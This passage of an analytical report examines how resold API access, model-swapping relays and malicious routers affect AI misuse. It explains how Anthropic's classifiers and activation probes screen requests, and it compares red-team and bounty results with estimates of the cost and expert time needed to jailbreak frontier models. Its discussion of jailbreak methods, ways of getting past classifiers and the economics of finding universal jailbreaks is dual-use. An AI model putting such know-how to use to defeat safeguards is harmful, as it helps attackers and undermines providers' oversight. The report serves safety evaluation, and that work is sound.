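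The big differences were in the opposite direction. Under the jailbreak that worked best on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official version scored 0.90 and the relays' versions about 0.67. The relays' lower scores may reflect worse answers rather than better safeguards. The scoring took account of whether an answer was valid as well as harmful, and a model that has become bad at medical questions may have become bad at harmful ones too. The audit shows that relays are unreliable, but it offers little evidence that they remove safeguards.

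Wu and colleagues' October 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 suggests that the problem also affects newer models. They asked each model 25 questions, five times each, through each relay and through the official API. Answers differed significantly from the official API's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. Six relays' answers differed again when they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The worst relay's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official one.

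Hidden instructions or altered settings could also explain wrong answers, so Wu and colleagues don't claim that these relays swapped models. Their test can also miss a relay that swaps models for only some requests. When they simulated a relay that answered a quarter of its Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, the test flagged it only 4% of the time. Their sample includes only relays with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, so it leaves out those that sell only in Chinese or only for cryptocurrency.

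### What a swapped model means for an attacker

If an attacker pays for Claude Opus 5 but receives a small open-weight model, his requests never reach the provider, so the provider's safeguards don't apply. But he also doesn't get the capability those safeguards protect. He has wasted his money on a model he could have downloaded and run unmonitored.

The substitute model may also be easier to jailbreak. If it answers a request that Claude would have refused, the attacker may wrongly believe he has jailbroken Claude. Researchers can make the same mistake, and Zhang and colleagues warn that attack success rates measured through a relay may not hold for the official model. A forum user's claim to have jailbroken a frontier model is therefore weak evidence if they used a relay.

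Poor answers do more damage to projects in which they are hard to check. A criminal who asks for malicious code can run it to see whether it works, but a novice who asks for a laboratory procedure may be unable to check it until weeks of work have failed. The novice also cannot tell whether the relay sent his most important question to the model he chose.

A relay could in principle help attackers more by selling a frontier model with a jailbreak already built in. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* mentions the possibility that an operator adds hidden instructions to every request so that the model complies with harmful ones. Wu and colleagues found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. These relays may be adding hidden instructions, but they may instead be overstating their token counts, and nobody has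 shown that any added text weakens safeguards. Selling a built-in jailbreak would also expose the relay's whole pool of accounts to bans.

### A second observer

The relay hides the customer from the provider, but its operator can read everything the customer sends, because the relay decrypts each request before encrypting it again for the provider. According to Qian, the operator's server can accumulate full prompts and answers, records of the tools an AI agent used, and details of the customer's code.

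Operators have good reasons to keep this material. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* points out that seeing the traffic lets an operator study customers and distil the models. Qian found collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where they came from. The collections may have come from relays, but this finding doesn't connect them to one. Customers can't check whether a relay keeps records, because storing a conversation doesn't change the answer.

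Researchers have caught some intermediaries attacking their users. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers, which are services that pass requests on to models. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. Two attacked only when certain conditions were met, so a brief check might find nothing wrong.

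Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers from 20 relays. This is compatible with the other results because Wu's team tested different relays and asked simple questions that contained no credentials worth stealing.

Even if the operator is honest, others may also see the traffic. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured servers as decoys, and other people's work began to pass through them. The researchers could see 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in an autonomous mode, in which a malicious intermediary could do a lot of damage before the user noticed.

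This is a privacy risk for a student who wants help with code, but an attacker gives the reseller, who may also be a criminal, a written record of his plans. Some Chinese developers warn that leaked conversations could be used for blackmail, according to Qian. Police who seized the server would also have the record. How easily the customer can be identified depends partly on how he paid. WeChat and Alipay payments can usually be traced to a person, but the service that Okta examined takes cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News.

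Still, most attackers would probably rather be seen by a relay operator than by the provider. The operator is unlikely to report a suspicious customer to the authorities, since that would draw attention to his own business, whereas the provider may well do so. An attacker who fears arrest is therefore safer with the relay as long as the operator stays silent and isn't raided, but the attacker can't be sure of either.

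### Which misuse gains most

Resale is most useful for misuse made up of many requests that each look harmless. A provider can detect such misuse mainly from who is asking and how the requests fit together, and a relay obscures both. Distillation is the clearest documented case. By the same reasoning, resale would also help a military laboratory in an excluded region that wants help with ordinary engineering, or a patient attacker with enough expertise to split a project into harmless-looking requests.

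Resold access helps less if an attacker wants an openly dangerous answer, because the attacker still needs a jailbreak that works on the real model and its classifiers. The relay allows more attempts before bans stop the attacker, and keeps the attacker's name out of the provider's records when those attempts fail.

The number of relay customers with such aims is unknown. Besides the services that Okta found on cybercrime forums, Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes offers of brokered API keys that quickly attracted interest. Many of the forum users needed help with basic setup. This is evidence of demand among criminals, but it doesn't show what they did with the access or whether the model helped them.

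Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyber operations to biological misuse. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't be used to estimate what share of misuse comes through relays. Providers could estimate that share by checking how many of the accounts they ban for serious misuse belonged to a reseller's pool. Relay operators have the conversations, but publishing them would incriminate both the operators and their customers. Qian's example of a terrorist using a relay to plan a biological attack is hypothetical, and she cites no actual case.

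## How do classifiers work, and how well have they held?

A relay hides who its customer is but normally passes on what they write, so the provider's classifiers can still block a dangerous request. Anthropic has published detailed tests of two generations of its classifiers. It organised most of them itself, and experts outside its bounty programmes have sometimes been better than the participants at getting past the classifiers.

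### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbid helping anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also ask a model to invent new attacks, and they add harmless questions from contractors. Each example has a label, "harmful" or "harmless", and training adjusts the classifier, which is also a language model, until its scores match the labels.

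The permitted categories are there to limit false positives. A classifier trained on too little harmless chemistry could learn to flag anything about the subject.

To cover a new danger, the developer rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. This process can be slow. Anthropic spent several weeks revising the biology rules for Claude Fable 5, a powerful model it released in June 2026, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

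### Where classifiers look

The first generation used one classifier to check the request and another to score the answer as the model generated each token. If the score rose too high, the second classifier cut the answer off. Cutting it off in time is a separate engineering problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers noticed the bug.

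The second classifier judged answers without seeing the request, so it could miss a harmful answer that made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together.

They also added a probe, which looks at the model's internal activity instead of its words. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it handles. The probe turns these into an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful:

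p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the weights and offset that the probe learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One odd token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the system averages scores over neighbouring tokens. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work on similar probes for Google's models.

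Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. Cunningham and colleagues have firmer evidence that combining the probe with an ordinary classifier catches more attacks than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because they lead only to a second check. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm.

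### After a flag

A provider can refuse a flagged request, pass it to a weaker model or keep it as evidence against the account. For Fable 5, Anthropic mostly passes flagged requests to a weaker model. Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests and Opus 4.8 answers flagged cyber requests, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user is told about the switch. The classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious.

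False positives do less harm when a weaker model answers the flagged request. A nurse whose question looks dangerous still gets help, while an attacker gets only what the weaker model's own safeguards allow. Not every kind of misuse can be handled this way. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 completely block attempts to extract their internal reasoning.

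Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to requests about biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest, but not to those about cybersecurity. An attacker who uses a stolen account won't pay the charge.

Telling users about a block also helps attackers, who learn that an attempt has failed. At launch, Fable 5 gave users no notice when its safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models intervened. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because they can be probed, while invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly. But it called its decision to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible.

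### The first generation, 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No jailbreak got answers to all ten questions, though nine of the 113 reports described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six.

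The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks in an automated test succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Rules covering all four kinds of weapon produced more false positives, about 1.74% of traffic.

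The two best-known results come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused almost half of all requests, and the practical version had been tested only against automated attacks.

In February 2025 Anthropic held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid $55,000 in prizes.

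Real attackers would have had a harder time for two reasons. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a would-be poisoner could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a provider could normally fix a weakness once it found one.

Willison objected to the bounty programme's focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they think a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of such an answer at each step. The chance of getting ten such answers in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the calculation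 as an illustration, and it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard.

Their argument is reasonable for a novice with a long project, but much weaker for a chemist stuck on one step or a criminal who needs a single working exploit.

### The second generation, 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in turn. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

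| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version of the system.

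The cost saving is too large to doubt, but the evidence for greater robustness rests on very few jailbreaks. If the final system had been as weak as the first-generation design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. There would still have been a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming each query had the same independent chance of success. At the two-stage cascade's rate, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is hardly evidence of an improvement over the cascade. The team also changed the questions and the bounty terms partway through the series.

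The size of the drop in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first-generation design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its 0.05% rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score conversations without blocking them.

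A universal jailbreak can exist even if nobody in a bounty programme finds one. No participant found one for the two-stage cascade, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Attackers who succeed may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two jailbreaks that had worked against the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that degrade the answers less.

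### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate first, setting the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

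Deciding what to block is hardest in cybersecurity, where a request often doesn't reveal whether its author means to attack a system or defend it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's classifiers at launch therefore blocked three kinds of requests: clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits; ambiguous requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities; and a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. The margin was much wider than for any earlier Claude model. A minor jailbreak may unlock only requests in this margin, where the answers do little harm, so a count of jailbreaks means little unless we know what each one unlocked.

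Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked, then relaxed the rules in August 2026, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. These topics are hard to screen because, for example, making a live vaccine means growing the germ that causes the disease.

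With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic changed which cybersecurity work it allows. The model may look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. It also may not search for flaws in compiled programs, probably because defenders usually have their own software's source code and attackers often don't. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber safeguards in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, intervened about 60% fewer times per session. Some of that drop comes from Anthropic allowing work it used to block, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifiers have become.

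Anthropic also says that tests, including some by two outside organisations, found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. The announcement gives no red-teaming hours, attack success rates or computing overhead for the safeguards, so readers can't tell from it whether they are stronger than Constitutional Classifiers++.

### Fifty thousand false alarms

Because nearly all requests are harmless, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

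- Harmless requests flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 50,000
- Harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Only about one in 527 flagged requests is actually harmful. If each flag took two minutes to review, the provider would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts to read them all, and five harmful requests would still get through.

Suppose a lower threshold raises detection to 99% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. The classifier then catches four more harmful requests a day and blocks about 450,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if each of the four could help start an epidemic, but not if they concern petty fraud.

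The problem is much easier if the provider looks at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 100 million requests come from five million accounts that send 20 each, and that five attackers send all the harmful ones. The provider investigates any account that gets three flags in a day. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent account has about a one in seven million chance of getting three flags, so the provider would investigate fewer than one innocent account a day on average. It would almost certainly catch all five attackers.

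Real flags are not random. A toxicologist could trigger three in a morning, so the provider would still investigate many innocent specialists. An attacker with a good jailbreak might get all 20 requests past the classifier, because a jailbreak that works once may work again. The attacker is easiest to catch earlier, when failed attempts to find a working jailbreak are triggering flags.

### Repairing classifiers and watching accounts

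*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated attack that got past the strongest deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

UK AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both have developed countermeasures. The institute is still working with them to test their defences and has not said how well the countermeasures work. It doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, and recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

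The attack took UK AISI months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. A novice working alone couldn't develop it, but a state service or a rival laboratory probably could. A skilled attacker could also sell a finished jailbreak to people who couldn't have made it.

UK AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It expects that the repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. The result is therefore strong evidence about the classifiers but weaker evidence about a provider's safeguards as a whole. But bans would be less effective against an attacker who can buy resold accounts cheaply.

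Anthropic has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. To monitor those customers, it is introducing a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. That could work well against a rogue employee, but less well if the customer is a shell company set up to resell access.

Providers also plan to repair classifiers quickly. Sharma and colleagues expected further testing to reveal new weaknesses and recommended rapid response alongside the classifiers. Anthropic now has a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. In June 2026 Anthropic took less than three weeks to add a classifier against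 one reported technique, though that classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

A provider can repair a weakness only after learning of it. Researchers report jailbreaks for money or recognition, and the provider will probably learn of a popular one from hacker forums or a rise in suspicious traffic. But an attacker who finds his own jailbreak, tells nobody and needs only a few dozen answers may finish before the provider discovers it.

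## What does it cost to jailbreak a frontier model?

Attackers who want to develop their own jailbreak will find it far harder on some models than on others. Testers measure the difficulty by the share of harmful requests that get through, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, or the money spent on the search.

These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A answers 5% of harmful requests, but no wording works on it reliably. Model B answers only 0.1% until somebody finds a universal jailbreak, after which it answers nearly everything. A criminal who needs one answer will get it sooner from A. A novice who needs 200 answers would have to send A about 4,000 requests and would probably lose many accounts. He would do better with B if he could buy the jailbreak, but not if he had to spend months looking for it himself.

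### One attempt and many

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares 15 closed models by the share of attacks that succeed. Cisco, which sells network and security products, tried both single requests and attacks that continued over several turns of a conversation. Single requests succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%.

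The order of the models changed too. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate for single requests, 2.19%, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 2.74%. A buyer who looked only at those results would have thought the two about equally safe, but in longer attacks Opus 4.5 rose to 11.16%, no longer the lowest, and GPT-5.4 rose to 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while the rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell.

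The same model can have very different scores depending on its settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast can reason before it answers or answer straight away. The success rate of longer attacks was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on. People who use the model inside another company's product can't see which setting that company chose.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking competitions, estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for models from November 2026.

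| Model | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% | 95% |

The last column shows the chance of at least one success in n attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against someone who needs only one answer and can keep trying.

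The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which isn't true of real attackers. An average success rate is too high for a beginner and too low for an expert. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. Many of the others may have given up early, but someone who sent 200 messages with a 2.8% chance each would have less than a 1% chance of failing every time, so skill probably explains much of the difference.

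Chemical and biological safeguards also weaken under sustained pressure, according to the tracker described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

If 1.4% of attempts succeed, an attacker who needs 200 answers about chemical weapons would have to send more than 14,000 requests. With a universal jailbreak that works three times in four, the attacker would need about 270. For a long project, then, the price of a universal jailbreak matters more than the success rate of an average request.

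### FAR.AI's prices

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it cost to jailbreak four closed models in July 2026. The team, from FAR.AI, used the providers' ordinary APIs. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced red teamer built another 500 by choosing combinations likely to work.

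The team first tested each jailbreak on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a jailbreak worked on at least half the requests in a domain, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those too, they tried it on the full set of 72. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72. The whole exercise took several hundred thousand prompts.

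| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The counts include every jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. The technical report found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini in biology, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is wrong to describe the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. Grok was cheapest to jailbreak in cyber, at $24. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 jailbreaks.

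The expert's results are more worrying than the prices. Of the jailbreaks the expert designed, 77% were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Someone with that experience would usually need only one or two tries on Grok. The tokens would then cost very little, and nearly all the cost would come from acquiring the expertise.

### How to price something nobody found

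The prices in the table are averages: what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Since an attacker needs only one, Timm and colleagues also modelled a thrifty attacker who tests each jailbreak on eight requests, drops the weak ones and checks the rest on 103. In slightly simplified notation, he should expect to pay

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × R

where c is the price of one request, s the share of jailbreaks that pass the eight-request screen, N the number of candidates, W the number expected to pass both steps, and R a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. Suppose a request costs two cents and one jailbreak in ten passes the screen. Each candidate then takes 17.5 requests on average, or 35 cents. If one in 200 is universal, the search costs $70, and if the successes are so alike that R is 2, it costs $140.

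By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, again leaving out biology. Cyber is the cheapest of Grok's four domains by the simple average but the most expensive by this method. The ranking of the models is more stable. Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions over a wide range.

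When no jailbreak works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The team therefore sets W to 3, because if the expected number of successes were any higher, the chance of seeing none would be less than 5%. This gives about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same for Grok and Gemini in biology. If the team had tested twice as many jailbreaks and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled. It therefore depends on how much FAR.AI searched, and it covers only random searches through the same pool of techniques.

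### Who decides that an attack worked

A tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a jailbreak will overcount them. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that OpenAI now trains models to respond to some dangerous questions with harmless material. For example, a model asked how to build explosives might offer a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture.

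Timm and colleagues therefore had three automated graders check whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. Staff also labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Because the graders miss some successes, the test is much stricter than its 75% threshold suggests. If they miss successes at random, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify as universal. The effect can't be quite that strong, because the graders found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, and the 600 answers were not a random sample. But the clean results in biology may be partly due to the grading.

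Gleave's alternative explanation is that developers worked on biology first, and he thinks the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer there than in chemistry, where the weapons themselves are public knowledge and their manufacture overlaps with ordinary industry. Both explanations could be true. Gray Swan's newer results don't show the same advantage, since all three models in its table were slightly easier to break in biology than in chemistry.

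Half of FAR.AI's requests stated a harmful purpose openly, and the other half asked for technical details without giving a reason. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all the openly harmful requests. Gleave says that with a jailbreak, these were barely harder to get answered than the others. He suspects that developers don't bother to harden models against openly stated intentions because an attacker can rephrase the request.

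### Costs that the price leaves out

FAR.AI's prices cover only API tokens, not wages. Unlike the scoring that Clymer and colleagues propose, they also don't factor in account bans. Gleave considers bans weak at present because resellers let banned users return cheaply.

Replacing banned accounts can add up, even when each one is cheap. An attacker picking candidates at random would have to try about 16 to find one universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, which means about 640 requests in the first round alone. Suppose the provider banned an account after every 20 suspicious requests and a replacement cost $2. The attacker would need 32 accounts for $64, more than doubling the $58 cost. Against Claude Fable 5, the attacker would use up 2,000 accounts trying 1,000 random jailbreaks without finding a universal one. An operation on that scale is also easier to notice.

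Resold access, by contrast, lowers the price. If a relay offers a 90% discount and supplies the right model, a search that costs $58 at official prices would cost about $6, and a $14,000 search would cost $1,400.

More seriously, Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts itself to the model's responses, partly because running such a search for each of their many requests would have cost too much. This excluded UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that someone who recombines public techniques will fail, but little evidence about whether a state service would.

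Prices also go out of date quickly. In August, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), from the security vendor F5, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last among the models it covered, which agrees with FAR.AI. By November, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* had the newer Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. Only about one point separated the two, and F5's score also counts prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. F5 also tests common attacks, which a developer can learn to block fairly quickly. Still, Grok 4.7 may not be as cheap to break as Grok 4.5 was.

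### Expert hours

UK AISI measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that his colleagues needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

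Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently yields accurate, harmful information for a process that takes many exchanges with the model. He doesn't set a percentage for "consistently", so his results aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that the team has found such jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". The 40-fold improvement looks less dramatic because the team attacked the older model with a public method it already knew. The 10 minutes therefore cover only the time to apply an attack, not to invent one. The choice of subject also matters almost as much as the choice of model. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The latest models from different providers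 took between half an hour and five hours.

But the team also became more skilled over the same period. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. With the skills it had six months earlier, the team might have needed even longer to jailbreak the newer model.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. UK AISI and Gray Swan ran a competition in which people attacked many models. They then compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the improvement in robustness mainly to companies that invested in classifiers and extra training. This fits FAR.AI's finding that Claude and GPT models, whose developers have worked on layered safeguards for more than a year, withstood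 attacks while two other flagship models did not.

More recent estimates of the expert time needed range from hours to weeks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team at UK AISI had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Gleave says a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two estimates may refer to different subjects and standards of success, and the UK AISI team also had tools it had spent years building.

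At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,050 and three full weeks would cost $18,000. Clymer and colleagues' novice has up to $30,000, so he could in theory afford either. But he would struggle to find an expert willing to help with a weapon, and each person he approached might report him. A state service already employs such experts. A criminal group could probably hire one for fraud or hacking, where $18,000 is a modest investment if the crime is profitable.

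Davies and Gleave disagree about the outlook for defences against jailbreaks. Gleave worked on adversarial attacks for a decade and long doubted that anyone could defend against them. He now believes that defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many exchanges, since the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep cooperating without any monitor noticing. Davies said in December 2025 that developers were a long way from solving the problem against dedicated adversaries. Their views are easier to reconcile if they have different attackers in mind. A defence that takes an expert several weeks to break will stop most people, but UK AISI's unbroken record of success suggests that it won't stop a well-funded team.

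### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards but make its answers worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. It is hard to measure on real weapons questions because somebody would have to check whether the instructions work.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) got around this by jailbreaking models trained to refuse maths questions and marking their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, according to The Cognitive Revolution. An attacker who lost that much accuracy would get past the safeguard but gain almost nothing. But 92% was the worst case, and a jailbroken model's ability to do maths may not be a good guide to its ability to explain chemistry.

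*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become more capable and has almost disappeared in the newest ones. This result removes one reason to feel safe about Anthropic's products, so the company had no obvious interest in publishing it. Perhaps the tax shrinks because stronger models cope better with the convoluted requests that jailbreaks involve.

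Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had found that jailbreaks substantially reduced the performance of the older Claude Opus 4, though one of the two reduced it much more than the other. An attacker with several jailbreaks can test them on harmless questions and keep the one that reduces performance least. The average loss therefore overstates what a careful attacker would lose, though a novice may not know to run such a test.

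Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers they obtained were accurate, so some of their 63 random jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 may have produced detailed nonsense. Even so, they advise against relying on the jailbreak tax for safety. Uplift depends on how a degraded answer from a very capable model compares with an undamaged one from a weaker model, and the degraded answer may be better.

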